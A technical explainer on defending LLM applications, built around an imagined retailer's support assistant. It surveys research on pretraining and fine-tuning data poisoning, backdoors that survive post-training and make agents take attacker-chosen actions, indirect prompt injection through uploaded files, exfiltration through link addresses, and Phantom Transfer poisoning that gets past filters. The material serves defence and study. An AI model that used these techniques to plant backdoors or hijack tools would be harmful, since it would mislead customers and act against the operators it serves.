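# Defending LLM Applications at the Training, Retrieval and Orchestration Stages

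## How an LLM application is built and where attackers can reach it

A large language model (LLM) takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software around it selects one, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again. An LLM application is a larger program that supplies the model with instructions and documents and often acts on its output. Examples include customer support assistants, coding tools and email assistants.

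Attackers can reach an LLM application through the model's training data, the documents the application fetches while it runs, and the software that connects the model to users and tools. Defenders can work at the same three points, called the training, retrieval and orchestration stages. A layer is a defence, or group of defences, that acts at one of these stages.

An imaginary retailer has an online support assistant. To build it, the retailer took another firm's general model and trained it further on several years of its own support tickets. When a customer asks a question, the assistant looks up passages in the retailer's help pages and in files that customers have uploaded, such as receipts and warranty forms. It can also issue refunds and send email.

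Real systems come close to the imaginary retailer's assistant. In *Before the Ticket*, Barezi, Kabuo and Nerella (2026) describe an assistant for users of Purdue University's computing clusters that combines a model trained on resolved tickets with a search over the user guides. That assistant only gives advice. The customer service agent in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), a platform for testing agents under attack, is closer in its ability to act, since it carries out refunds and order changes directly. Companies typically still require a person to approve high-impact actions, according to *DTap*, but vendors are steadily widening what the software may do alone. The retailer's assistant starts out with no such approval step.

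### Training: web text, tickets and the model file

Pretraining is the first and largest phase of training. A developer runs an enormous amount of text through the model and adjusts its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its predictions, so that it gives a higher probability to the token that actually came next. Much of that text comes from the open web, so in principle anyone who can publish a page can add to the training data. Dataset publishers may also distribute a list of web addresses instead of the text itself. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, notes in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that an attacker may be able to buy some of the listed domains and replace their content.

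Fine-tuning continues the training on a much smaller set of examples of the behaviour the developer wants. For the retailer, each example pairs a customer's question with the answer a good support agent would give. Raw tickets must be converted into such pairs. At Purdue, a ticket held the whole conversation, including signatures and quoted email, so Barezi and colleagues used an LLM to extract the question and its resolution. They then had the model rewrite replies in which an engineer reported having changed something, because an assistant trained on such replies will claim to have taken actions that it cannot take. After further cleaning, they had 11,244 training pairs. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026), which concerns another customer support agent, switched to examples generated by a second "teacher" model because human operators had often relied on information that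 the agent could not look up.

Security here depends on who writes the text. Customers write one side of every ticket and staff write the other, and a support desk has to accept tickets from strangers. Any model used to extract, rewrite or generate examples also affects the text on both sides.

Data poisoning means placing content in training data or a knowledge base so that a system later behaves as the attacker wants. The system may give false answers on one topic, or it may contain a backdoor, which is behaviour hidden in a trained model that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, such as an unusual phrase. A backdoored support assistant would handle ordinary questions well and pass ordinary tests, but approve a forbidden refund when the phrase appeared. The main countermeasure before training is sanitisation, which means removing or rewriting unwanted items in a dataset.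 Sanitisation is easier with provenance, a verifiable record of where an item came from and who changed it. The cleaning at Purdue was a kind of sanitisation, but it targeted private details and misleading replies, and an attacker's entry could well have survived it.

The retailer is also exposed because it downloaded its model instead of pretraining one. An attacker can build a malicious model and offer it for others to adopt, which NIST calls model poisoning. Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, extend this concern to the files distributed with a model: adapters (small sets of extra parameters that alter its behaviour), the tokenizer (which cuts text into tokens), and the code that loads everything.

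### The knowledge base and the retriever

A model's training data ends at a point in time, so it doesn't cover later changes, such as a retailer's updated return policy. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) addresses this by fetching passages relevant to a question and giving them to the model with the question. The stored documents and the index built from them form the knowledge base.

To build one, software first extracts readable text from each source, such as a web page or PDF, and then splits it into passages, often called chunks. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) explains that a long passage obscures its main point, while a short one may split an idea. The Purdue system cut 849 pages into 5,388 passages of up to 900 characters, each headed by its section title. An embedding model, usually far smaller than the LLM, then converts each passage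 into a vector, which is a list of numbers (384 in the Purdue system). Passages with similar meanings have vectors that are close together.

The retriever is the component that ranks passages by similarity to the question and returns the best k of them, the top k. It embeds the question with the same model and compares the result with the stored vectors. A common measure is cosine similarity. If E(q) is the vector for the question and E(d) the vector for a passage, then

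sim(q, d) = E(q) · E(d) / (‖E(q)‖ ‖E(d)‖)

which equals 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction. Many systems then apply a reranker, a slower model that scores the question and a passage together. Purdue's retriever takes 40 candidates from the embedding search and 40 from a keyword search, reranks them all, and passes the best six to the LLM.

A passage ranks highly because it resembles the question, and the formula doesn't measure whether the passage is true or who wrote it. Mu and colleagues therefore give two conditions that a poisoned passage must meet: the retriever has to return it for the target question, and it then has to steer the model's answer. An attacker who can get a document into the knowledge base needs no access to the model.

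How serious this is depends on who can add documents. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) rates the danger from retrieved data as low for a very similar chatbot, built for a furniture retailer, but it assumes that the data are internal and contain no product reviews. That assumption fails if the knowledge base accepts customer uploads, because any customer can then add text that the assistant may later retrieve. An attacker could mislead other customers with a false passage about return periods, or deny them service with a passage designed to make the assistant decline a topic.

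Retrieval can also leak private data. If the retriever searches all customers' uploads to answer each question, a customer can see the contents of someone else's receipt without having poisoned anything. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats this extraction of private knowledge as an attack surface separate from poisoning.

### Why instructions and data arrive as one stream

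An orchestration framework is the software that assembles prompts, calls the retriever and the model, and carries out the model's tool requests. The prompt is the full text the model receives before it produces an answer. The retailer's prompt contains the system prompt (the company's standing instructions), descriptions of the refund and email tools, the top k passages, the conversation so far and the customer's latest message.

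A developer handles these as separate items with labels. The model does not receive them that way. As Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a piece of developer documentation, explains, the framework converts the list of messages into a single sequence of tokens, usually with special control tokens that mark where each speaker's turn begins. The model then continues the sequence by computing

P(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, x₂, …, xₜ)

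where some of the x's come from the company's instructions and others from a stranger's PDF. They all enter the calculation in the same way, as earlier tokens. No separate input records which of them carry authority.

Control tokens carry an intended ranking. As Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) describe it in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, system prompts outrank user messages, and models should treat tool output as information rather than instructions. Developers train models to respect this ranking, but training makes compliance more likely without guaranteeing it. Ye and colleagues argue that models infer the source of a text largely from how it sounds, so a passage phrased like a user's request can gain the same authority as a real one.

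In a prompt injection attack, the model treats text from an untrusted source as an instruction. The attacker can type the instruction directly or hide it in content the model reads, such as a web page or file, which is called indirect prompt injection. An uploaded receipt with a line telling the assistant to refund the order would be an attempt at the indirect kind. A receipt with a false date can also mislead the model, which may rely on the date as evidence, but a filter that searches for commands is unlikely to flag it because it contains no instruction.

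The most famous earlier case of software confusing data with instructions is SQL injection, where an attacker types database commands into a web form. Parameterised queries solve that problem by ensuring that the database engine never interprets the form's contents as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written in December 2025 for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C warns against expecting an equivalent fix for prompt injection, because inside an LLM "there is only ever 'next token'". He concludes that prompt injection may never be fully preventable and that designers should concentrate on limiting its likelihood and consequences.

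*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) offers a proof that perfect prevention is impossible for models that map instructions and data into the same vector space with no enforced separation. It compares these models to ordinary computers, which keep code and data in one memory and have suffered from buffer overflows as a result. The claim covers only this design, which is the usual one, and leaves open how often attacks succeed in practice. Other designs exist at small scale. *Multi-Stream LLMs* (2026), for example, describes experimental models that take system, user and assistant text in separate streams.

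### From text to action

Generation ends in either an answer or a tool call. A tool call is also text, in a fixed format that names a function and its inputs, such as a refund function with an order number and an amount. The model cannot issue the refund itself, so the framework reads the text and runs the function with credentials the company has given it. The result goes back into the prompt, the model runs again, and the cycle may repeat several times. A system that works in this loop is called an agent. Each cycle can add more outside text to the prompt, such as an email from a stranger that a tool returns.

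Natanzi and Tang regard the "confused deputy" as the most dangerous pattern in such systems. A user delegates authority to an agent, and content from an attacker leads the agent to use that authority for the attacker's purposes. For example, an attacker who has no right to issue refunds could get the retailer's assistant to issue one. The principle of least privilege limits this risk by giving each component only the access its task needs. A refund tool that can touch only the logged-in customer's orders is much less useful to an attacker than one that accepts any order number. Data can also leak without a powerful tool. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* notes that a chatbot's reply can carry private data out inside the address of a link or an image.

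The framework is also ordinary software, built from third-party packages. An attacker who exploits a flaw in its code or tampers with one of those packages gets whatever access the framework has, without having to manipulate the model.

### The attackers, and how long their work lasts

NIST sorts attackers by what they control: training data, the model itself, the resources the model takes in while running, or only the queries they send. Natanzi and Tang add the supply-chain attacker, who tampers with files or packages, and the insider with privileged access to prompts, logs and data stores. One person can fit several of these categories. An ordinary customer of the retailer files tickets, uploads documents and chats with the assistant, which gives them some control over training data, resources and queries without breaking into anything.

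| Point of entry | Who can write to it | What they could gain | How long the effect lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text | Anyone whose pages a developer collects | False answers; a backdoor | The life of the model and of models derived from it |
| Model files and adapters | Their makers and distributors | A backdoor, including one that sets off tool calls | Until the company replaces the files |
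| Past tickets | Customers, staff, models that rewrite tickets | False answers, refusals, a backdoor | Until the company retrains from a clean starting model without the bad tickets |
| Knowledge base | Staff, uploading customers, owners of collected pages | False answers, refusals; through injected instructions, leaks and unauthorised actions | Until someone removes the passage and updates the index |
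| Conversation | Any customer | Leaked data, unauthorised actions | That conversation, unless the application stores a memory of it |
| Framework code | Package maintainers, insiders | Anything the framework is able to do | Until someone repairs or replaces the code |

The durations near the top of the table are long because later training does not reliably erase earlier training. NIST cites work in which backdoors persisted after downstream users fine-tuned a model and after additional safety training. The retailer therefore cannot rely on training with its tickets to remove something planted during pretraining.

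An attack made in a conversation can have effects that outlast it. An email cannot be unsent, and a refund may be hard to recover. If the retailer files finished chats as tickets, a hostile message can also end up in training data months later, where its effects last longer.

### Whether one layer can stand in for another

Researchers usually grade a defence by its attack success rate (ASR), the share of attack attempts that reach the attacker's goal in a test. This rate depends heavily on the attacker. A defence that stops every previously published attack may do badly against an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and designs the attack against it. Certified robustness, by contrast, is a proof that an output stays acceptable whatever the attacker does, but only within a stated limit, such as at most two false passages out of ten retrieved.

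Few companies can afford the best available defence at every stage, and the retailer cannot inspect its model's pretraining data. Companies therefore need to know whether a defence at one stage can make up for a missing one at another.

There is a reasonable case that controls at the orchestration stage can protect an LLM application on their own. However an attack begins, it can issue a refund through the assistant only by using the refund tool. A firm cap on refunds, enforced in code outside the model, holds whether the request came from a backdoor, a poisoned passage or a persuasive customer. If orchestration controls catch every attack, defenses at the training and retrieval stages are not essential.

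But the cap does not protect a customer who receives a false answer about the return period, because no tool call takes place. Xu and colleagues argue that defences help at the stages they protect, so detecting injected instructions or aligning the model better does not by itself stop attackers from poisoning the knowledge base or extracting private documents from it. Natanzi and Tang also doubt that the protection from separate defences adds up, since components that are safe alone can interact unsafely once a model chains them together. Both arguments rest on where each defence acts, so measurements are still needed to show how much a layer protects its own stage and how much of that protection carries over to the others.

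## Filtering the web text used for pretraining

The retailer downloaded its model, so it had no influence over the web pages used in pretraining. The model's developer selected them through curation, which means running a crawl (a mass download of web pages) through a series of programs that discard or alter text. Curation is the main opportunity for sanitisation before pretraining. It can remove poison, personal data and dangerous knowledge such as instructions for making weapons, although a retrieved document may still supply that knowledge to the model later.

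Developers designed most curation steps to get better models at lower cost, not to stop attackers. Poisoned text can therefore pass a step if it doesn't resemble the junk that the step targets.

### From source list to training set

Curation begins with a list of sources, which may be web addresses instead of text. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed that an attacker could buy expired domains on such a list and replace their content. For $60, the researchers could have bought enough domains to poison 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two large collections of captioned images. A publisher can guard against such swaps by listing a cryptographic hash next to each address. A hash is a short string computed from a file's contents, and in practice any change to the file produces a different hash. The downloader can then discard files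 that don't match.

Carlini and colleagues also described an attack on datasets built from snapshots of Wikipedia. An attacker who knows when the next snapshot is due can edit an article just beforehand, and the edit stays in the snapshot even if moderators reverse it minutes later. Publishers can make snapshot times unpredictable or hold back recent edits until moderators have had time to check them.

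These defences require few resources, but they only protect against changes made at certain times, such as after a publisher lists a page. A matching hash proves that a file has not changed since it was listed, but the page may already have contained poison. Hash checks also reject pages whose owners have made harmless updates.

The next step is text extraction, in which a program is meant to remove menus, advertisements and code from each downloaded page and keep only the main text. It often keeps readers' comments too, so a commenter's words can enter the dataset as part of someone else's article.

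Heuristic rules then check each document using little compute. The rules for FineWeb, a large public dataset of web text, remove documents with many repeated lines and paragraphs, according to *GneissWeb* (2025), a paper on a dataset derived from it. Rules like this catch spam and broken pages, but they don't check whether a fluent paragraph is true.

Language filters remove documents in languages the developer does not want, and quality filters give each remaining document a score. The quality filter is usually a small classifier trained to recognise text that resembles a trusted example, such as a Wikipedia article or teaching material. It scores the document as a whole, so a short comment under a good article may have little effect on the score. The score also does not measure truth, and in one test the filter passed a comment claiming that gravity does not exist in Australia.

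Deduplication removes repeated text, which wastes computing time and makes models more likely to memorise it. Exact methods look for identical passages. As Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024), in *Mosaic Memory*, recount, developers commonly remove any run of at least 50 tokens that appears more than once. Exact methods miss copies with small edits, new formatting or reordered paragraphs, which is why many pipelines also use the fuzzy methods described in *FOLD* (2026). These treat each document as a set of short word sequences and measure how far two sets overlap:

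J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

This quantity, the Jaccard similarity, is 1 for identical sets and 0 for sets with nothing in common. Calculating it for every pair among billions of documents would take too long. MinHash instead reduces each document to a short list of numbers, constructed so that the share of matching numbers in two lists estimates the Jaccard similarity of the two documents. Deduplication of either kind works against an attacker who posts the same text on thousands of pages, but does much less against one who uses a language model to write a different version for each page.

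Some developers finish with synthetic rewriting, in which a language model rephrases untidy web pages as clean prose. They do this to improve the text, but it also destroys attacks that depend on exact wording.

### Keeping personal data out of the model

Developers can reduce memorisation of personal data by scrubbing it or by deduplicating the text that contains it. Scrubbing programs search for items with a recognisable form, such as email addresses and phone numbers, and delete them or replace them with a placeholder. However, many personal facts, such as someone's illness or the school their children attend, have no fixed form, so these programs can miss them.

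Deduplication works because models memorise repeated text much more readily than text they see once, as Lee and colleagues established in 2022. Removing exact repeats cut verbatim memorisation about tenfold, according to the account in the deduplication paper *Merlin* (2026). But as *Randomized Masked Finetuning* (2025) describes, a method that looks for long repeated passages will miss an email address that appears in many otherwise different documents. Scrubbing complements deduplication because it can catch that address.

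Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, measured the effect of repetition under controlled conditions. They pretrained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on either 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. They inserted made-up biographies, among other texts, into some of the training sets and chose at random how many times each would appear (0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256). They then simulated an attacker who knows some facts about a person and wants to get another from the model.

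When the smaller dataset contained 16 copies of a biography, an attacker who already knew most of its facts could extract the missing one from the 8-billion-parameter model nearly every time. An attacker who knew only the name did much worse. Memorisation rose more slowly with the number of copies when the same biographies were spread through 500 billion tokens, and the larger model needed fewer copies than the smaller one to memorise a biography. In tests on 1-billion-parameter models, biographies that appeared only in the first quarter of training had become harder to extract by the end, while those that appeared only in the last quarter were easier to extract than if they had been spread throughout. Wei and colleagues therefore recommend that developers deduplicate sensitive data, put it early in training and dilute it with more text.

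The link with repetition may be weaker after fine-tuning. *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models* (2026) found that repetition did not consistently make it easier to recover a particular person's details. This matters more for the retailer's tickets than for web text.

Models also learn from inexact copies, which is a more serious problem for pretraining. Wei and colleagues trained models on paraphrases of the biographies and could still extract the facts. When there were many copies, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on paraphrases was more vulnerable to an attacker who knew only the name than the one trained on exact copies. It seems to have learned the facts rather than a fixed string of words.

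Shilov and colleagues found a similar effect with smaller changes. They fine-tuned a model on books containing ten copies of a 100-token sequence and tested how well they could tell from the model's predictions whether it had seen the sequence. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, they scored 0.90 with exact copies and 0.87 when four tokens differed in each copy. A single copy gave 0.59. A filter that looks for identical runs of 50 tokens can miss all the altered copies.

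Near-duplicates are common in real data. *AI models may retain and expose sensitive personal data despite industry safeguards* (Ntumba, 2026) summarises later work by the same group at Imperial College London, which found that sequences with 1,000 exact duplicates also had more than 20,000 near-duplicates. A near-duplicate with a tenth of its text changed kept 60–80% of the effect of an exact duplicate. Stricter fuzzy matching would remove more near-duplicates, but it would also remove useful text that merely looks similar.

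Models can also reveal things that no scrubber would recognise as personal data. Wei and colleagues inserted chat logs under random usernames into the training data and asked the model which of ten usernames belonged to a person with a given description. At best, the model was right 34% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing, but this took 64 copies of each chat. Deduplication and scrubbing make extraction much harder, but they don't remove everything a determined attacker could use.

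### How few documents a backdoor needs

Diluting sensitive text with other text helps protect personal data. Many researchers assumed that dilution would also protect against poisoned text. If an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data, say 0.1%, attacking the largest models would require an impractical amount of text.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, which reported what were then the largest pretraining poisoning experiments. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for making the best use of a computing budget. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount of text. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents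 at random positions. They ran every combination three times, producing 72 models in total.

The backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish when the trigger appeared. Souly and colleagues measured success by perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. They compared each model's output with and without the trigger, and counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

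The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model. The larger model had seen over 20 times as much clean text, but this gave it no protection, possibly because larger models learn from fewer examples, which would offset the dilution.

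Souly and colleagues also tested a different backdoor by resuming the training of a 6.9-billion-parameter model and teaching it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Again, success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model was trained on, not on their share of the data. Fine-tuning experiments gave the same result, even when the number of clean examples rose from 1,000 to 100,000.

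An attacker could place far more than 250 documents in some datasets. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate by Carlini and colleagues that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the tokens in Wikipedia, equivalent to about 0.27% of Dolma, an open pretraining dataset. That 0.27% is more than a thousand times the share that was enough for the 13-billion-parameter model.

Still, 250 documents is not a general threshold for a dangerous backdoor. Producing gibberish is easy to learn, and more complex behaviours may take more examples. Souly and colleagues also put their documents straight into the training set, so no curation step could remove them. They did not test whether the backdoor would survive realistic post-training, which turns a pretrained model into an assistant and teaches it to refuse harmful requests. When they continued pretraining on clean text, the language-switching backdoor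 slowly weakened.

### How much poison gets past the filters

If a fraction s of an attacker's documents survives curation, the attacker must plant about 250/s documents to get 250 into the training set. A pipeline that removes 99% of the poisoned documents therefore raises the number the attacker must plant from 250 to 25,000. The attacker still needs only 250 in the training set as datasets grow, so the developer cannot rely on a larger dataset to make up for what curation misses.

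HalfLife, a method published in July 2026, estimates s for comments on ordinary web pages. Its developers examined a sample of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use, and multiplied three probabilities:

P(included) = P(injectable) × P(captured) × P(unfiltered)
= 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

An injectable page lets anyone post a comment without an account, and 3.4% of pages were injectable. Crawling and text extraction had a 71.9% chance of capturing the comment, and only 5.5% of captured material got through the filters. The overall probability that a comment survives is therefore about 0.13%, so it would take roughly 190,000 attempts to get 250 surviving documents. The introduction to the HalfLife paper gives 0.15%, which would reduce the number of attempts to about 167,000.

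These figures describe attempts on pages chosen at random. An attacker who posts only on pages with an open comment form avoids the first factor. The other two multiply to about 4%, so by the same reasoning some 6,300 comments would be enough. But HalfLife identified comment forms from the pages' code and did not test posting on real websites, where spam protection would block some attempts. The estimate also relies on one open pipeline, Dolma 3, and the large AI companies may crawl and filter differently. It is best treated as a rough guide to how many comments an attack would need.

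The researchers also tried to improve the comments by having a language model revise each one over several rounds, using feedback on whether earlier versions had survived the pipeline. The revisions did not significantly increase survival. This would make sense if the filters respond mostly to the rest of the page, which the attacker does not control.

Advertisements did not provide a way to insert text into the training data. About 93% of the more than one million advertising slots in the archived pages were empty placeholders, because advertisements load only when a browser runs the page's code, and none of the slots contained a text advertisement. The researchers then loaded 10,000 pages in a real browser. Most of the slots filled, but usually with a separate embedded page whose text the crawler could not read. About 6% contained readable text, and none of it came from an advertiser. Advertising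 networks isolate advertisements this way for their own reasons, so the protection for training data is accidental.

Synthetic rewriting removed some kinds of poison much more reliably than others. The HalfLife researchers inserted several kinds into documents that had passed the filters, then had a language model rephrase the documents paragraph by paragraph. Gibberish of the kind used by Souly and colleagues survived in 1.2% of documents. The trigger in poison meant to make a model answer harmful requests survived in 6.7%, and a claim that one company was better than another survived in 65.3%. Rewriting therefore almost eliminates the kind of attack behind the 250-document result. It is less effective against attacks on a model's beliefs, because a good paraphrase preserves meaning and so cannot be expected to remove a false statement written in normal prose.

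Developers could do more at the extraction step. The HalfLife researchers suggest removing comments or filtering them separately from the article, giving less weight to pages with open forms, and comparing successive copies of a page to find recent additions. Website owners could help by requiring accounts and limiting how often people post. The researchers did not measure how much these changes would reduce successful attacks.

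### What survives the rest of training

Poison in the training set can affect a finished application only if it survives post-training. HalfLife tested this with claims favouring one company over a rival, at 0.1% of training tokens. The table shows how much more often poisoned models preferred the favoured company than unpoisoned models of the same size, before and after instruction tuning (fine-tuning on examples of requests and good answers).

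| Model size (parameters) | Increase after pretraining | Increase after instruction tuning | Share of the effect remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 points | 7.4 points | 40% |
| 150 million | 20.1 points | 5.6 points | 28% |
| 260 million | 19.6 points | 4.9 points | 25% |
| 709 million | 20.7 points | 0.9 points | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 points | 2.6 points | 14% |

Pretraining poison changed the larger models as much as the smaller ones, but instruction tuning removed more of the effect in the larger models. When the claims were written as plain prose, without question-and-answer labels, instruction tuning removed the entire effect at 1.3 billion parameters. Taken alone, these results would suggest that large commercial models are fairly safe from this kind of poison.

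Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found the opposite trend for backdoors. They pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that operate a computer. The backdoor made the agent carry out an action the attacker had chosen. They gave each agent 32 attempts at every test prompt and counted the attack as successful if any attempt produced the action.

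When the trigger was ordinary text that could appear in a user's own request, the attack success rate after all post-training was 13.1% for the smallest model, 51.9% for the middle model and 92.7% for the largest. With a rare string as the trigger, the rate rose from 2.1% to 10.5%. The most effective poisoned text resembled ordinary technical writing, so filters have little to detect.

It is not clear why the two studies found different trends. Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at retaining a rare association through later training. Another possible reason is that clean examples can correct an opinion that affects many answers, but give the model no chance to unlearn a backdoor because they never include its trigger. Both studies used models far smaller than the leading commercial ones, so neither trend can safely be used to predict how those would behave.

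Hu and colleagues also tested smaller amounts of poison. A poisoning rate of 0.1% amounted to about 500,000 documents, far more than the 250 that Souly and colleagues needed. With 2,500 poisoned documents and the rare trigger, the 4-billion-parameter agent still performed the attacker's action on 1.4% of prompts. The exact rate is unreliable because it comes from a single training run and an intermediate amount of poison gave a lower rate. The result does suggest that a backdoor that causes harmful actions and survives post-training requires many more documents than one that produces gibberish in a model that has only been pretrained.

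Curation thus makes an attack harder, perhaps requiring several hundred times as much effort from an attacker who posts comments on random pages. The developer still cannot guarantee that the model has no backdoor, because nobody knows how many documents a given backdoor needs in a commercial model, and a patient attacker can keep posting. Hu and colleagues conclude that checking an agent's actions before they run is the more practical defence, since developers cannot be sure their data are clean. The retailer should therefore assume that its downloaded model could contain a backdoor, even if the developer filtered the data carefully.

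## Filtering fine-tuning data

The retailer can't inspect the web pages its downloaded model was trained on, but it can check every ticket it plans to use for fine-tuning. Purdue's assistant needed only 11,244 examples, few enough for a company to have a language model read each one. Even such close inspection may miss poison that an attacker has tried to hide.

### How the filters work

A word-frequency filter compares the suspect data with a reference dataset. For each word w, it computes

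ratio(w) = f_suspect(w) / (f_reference(w) + λ/|D_reference|)

where f is the word's share of all words in a dataset, and the last term prevents division by zero when the reference lacks the word. The filter removes every example that contains a word whose ratio is above a threshold. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, set the threshold so that the filter would discard at most 5% of a clean dataset. This method works well against a backdoor with a rare trigger word, which appears far more often in poisoned data than elsewhere. It would also discard tickets about a product the retailer had just launched.

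Other filters convert each example into a vector, as a retriever does with passages, and look for outliers. Activation clustering sorts the vectors into groups and typically treats an unusually small group as suspect. Spectral signatures finds the direction v in which the vectors vary most and gives each example x a score:

score(x) = (v · (x − μ))²

Here μ is the average vector. The defender removes the examples with the highest scores. If the poisoned examples share a feature that clean ones lack, that feature may account for much of the variation, in which case the poisoned examples lie far from the average along v.

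An LLM judge reads the examples and flags suspicious ones. Draganov and colleagues used a judge that first reads up to 1,000 examples and describes any pattern that looks like poisoning, then checks every example against that description. Unlike a filter based on word counts, a judge can recognise a harmful idea expressed in ordinary words.

Paraphrasing uses a language model to rewrite every answer in the dataset, without trying to identify poisoned data. Some developers rewrite web pages in much the same way.

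The filters all depend on poisoned examples differing detectably from clean ones in vocabulary, vectors or meaning. Paraphrasing depends on the rewrite changing whatever part of an example carries the poison.

Steinhardt, Koh and Liang worked out in 2017 what such an assumption could guarantee. For simple classifiers and a defender who removes outliers before training, they derived an upper limit on the damage a given share of poisoned data can do. Poisoned examples must stay close to the clean data to survive the filter, which leaves little room for harm in some datasets but a lot in others. The same researchers later designed attacks that got past several common filters, partly by placing poisoned examples close together so that none looked isolated.

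### Phantom Transfer

Draganov and colleagues demonstrated this problem in language models with an attack whose poisoned examples look almost exactly like clean ones. The attack builds on subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025. They found that a model trained on strings of numbers could develop a preference for owls if the model that generated the numbers had been told to love owls. The effect nearly vanished when the two models came from different families, so subliminal learning seemed to pose little practical danger.

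Phantom Transfer works across model families. Two teacher models, Google's Gemma-3-12B and OpenAI's GPT-4.1, wrote short answers to the prompts in Alpaca, a public dataset of 52,000 instructions. They were told to favour one of four targets: Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Joseph Stalin or the United Kingdom. Filtering then removed every answer that matched one of about 100 patterns associated with the target, or in which an LLM judge found any trace of favourable sentiment. The remaining data looked like ordinary data for training a model to answer briefly. One answer in the pro-UK dataset, for example, converts 15 degrees Celsius to Fahrenheit.

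The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 Mini, Gemma-3-12B and OLMo-2-13B as students on these answers. They asked each student 50 versions of a question such as which religion it liked best. When Gemma-3 was the teacher, the students named the target in 51% of their answers on average, compared with less than 1% after training on clean data. GPT-4.1 was a less consistent teacher and barely transmitted a preference for Stalin. Three other students, from the Gemma-4, Llama-3.1 and Qwen3 families, named the target in 6% to 96% of answers.

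The table shows how often the students named the target after the researchers applied each of the main defences to Gemma-3's data. Each figure is an average over four students and four targets.

| Defence | What the defender knows | Answers naming the target |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 51% |
| Random removal of 10% of examples | Nothing about the attack | 56% |
| Word frequency | Nothing about the attack | 52% |
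| Word frequency | Has a clean version of the same dataset | 53% |
| LLM judge | Nothing about the attack | 53% |
| LLM judge | The target and exactly how the attack works | 48% |
| Paraphrasing every answer | Nothing about the attack | 36% |

Random removal, the baseline, is unlikely to have strengthened the attack, so its 56% result suggests that differences of a few points between defences are noise. Only paraphrasing made a clear difference, and even then the students named the target in more than a third of their answers.

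The filters failed because they missed nearly all of the poisoned examples. None removed more than 6% of them, about the rate at which the uninformed versions flagged clean examples (3.6% for word frequency and 7.8% for the judge). The word-frequency filter tended to flag examples with code formatting. The fully informed judge removed an answer from the pro-UK dataset that listed tea and rain as examples of liquids.

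Draganov and colleagues also checked that their filters worked. Both uninformed filters caught every example of a published backdoor that used a strange trigger word. The informed judge caught every poisoned example in four subtler attacks. Informed word counts, tested on two of those attacks, missed one.

Draganov and colleagues tested five more defences on GPT-4.1 Mini. Four looked for outliers among vectors: activation clustering, spectral signatures, a refinement of spectral signatures called SPECTRE, and isolation forest, which measures how easily random divisions of the data separate one example from the rest. After these defences, the model still named the target in 30% to 82% of its answers. The fifth was a classifier trained on labelled poison from the same attack, which a real defender would not have. It eliminated the preference for Stalin, but the model still named the other targets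 in 34% to 56% of its answers. Their total of 11 defences consists of these five, the five filtering and paraphrasing defences in the table, and the random baseline.

It is not clear what carries the preference from teacher to student, but another experiment makes leftover praise for the target an unlikely explanation. The researchers altered a teacher's internal activations so that it openly praised the target, and left all of the praise in the training data. Students picked up the preference less well from this data than from the filtered answers. Draganov and colleagues suggest that models from different families learn similar associations between subtle wording and particular subjects during pretraining. If so, a filter that removes mentions of the target would miss the wording that transfers the preference.

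### What Phantom Transfer requires, and whether audits reveal it

Every answer in the main datasets came from the attacker. When Draganov and colleagues mixed in clean answers, the attack's success depended on the share of examples that were poisoned, so 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000. For the backdoors that Souly and colleagues tested, success depended instead on the absolute number of poisoned examples.

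A customer who files a few dozen tickets therefore could not carry out this attack on the retailer, but someone who supplies a whole dataset or controls the teacher model that generates one could. The experiments were also limited to short answers, and they measured a stated preference instead of a harmful action. Cost prevented the researchers from repeating each condition, and they did not formally test whether human reviewers would notice anything.

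In a backdoored version, half of the 50,000 examples were poisoned. The resulting models favoured Catholicism mainly when the prompt mentioned Reagan, though other references to the United States had a weaker effect. Neither paraphrasing nor the fully informed judge stopped this attack.

Draganov and colleagues then audited the finished models. Petri, a tool in which one LLM interrogates a model and another assesses the conversation, gave poisoned models about the same scores as a clean one. Asking the model about its favourite things worked better. A judge reported that something was off in every evaluation of the standard attack, but also in 30% of evaluations of the clean model. A third method, giving the model the start of a revealing sentence to finish, had mixed results.

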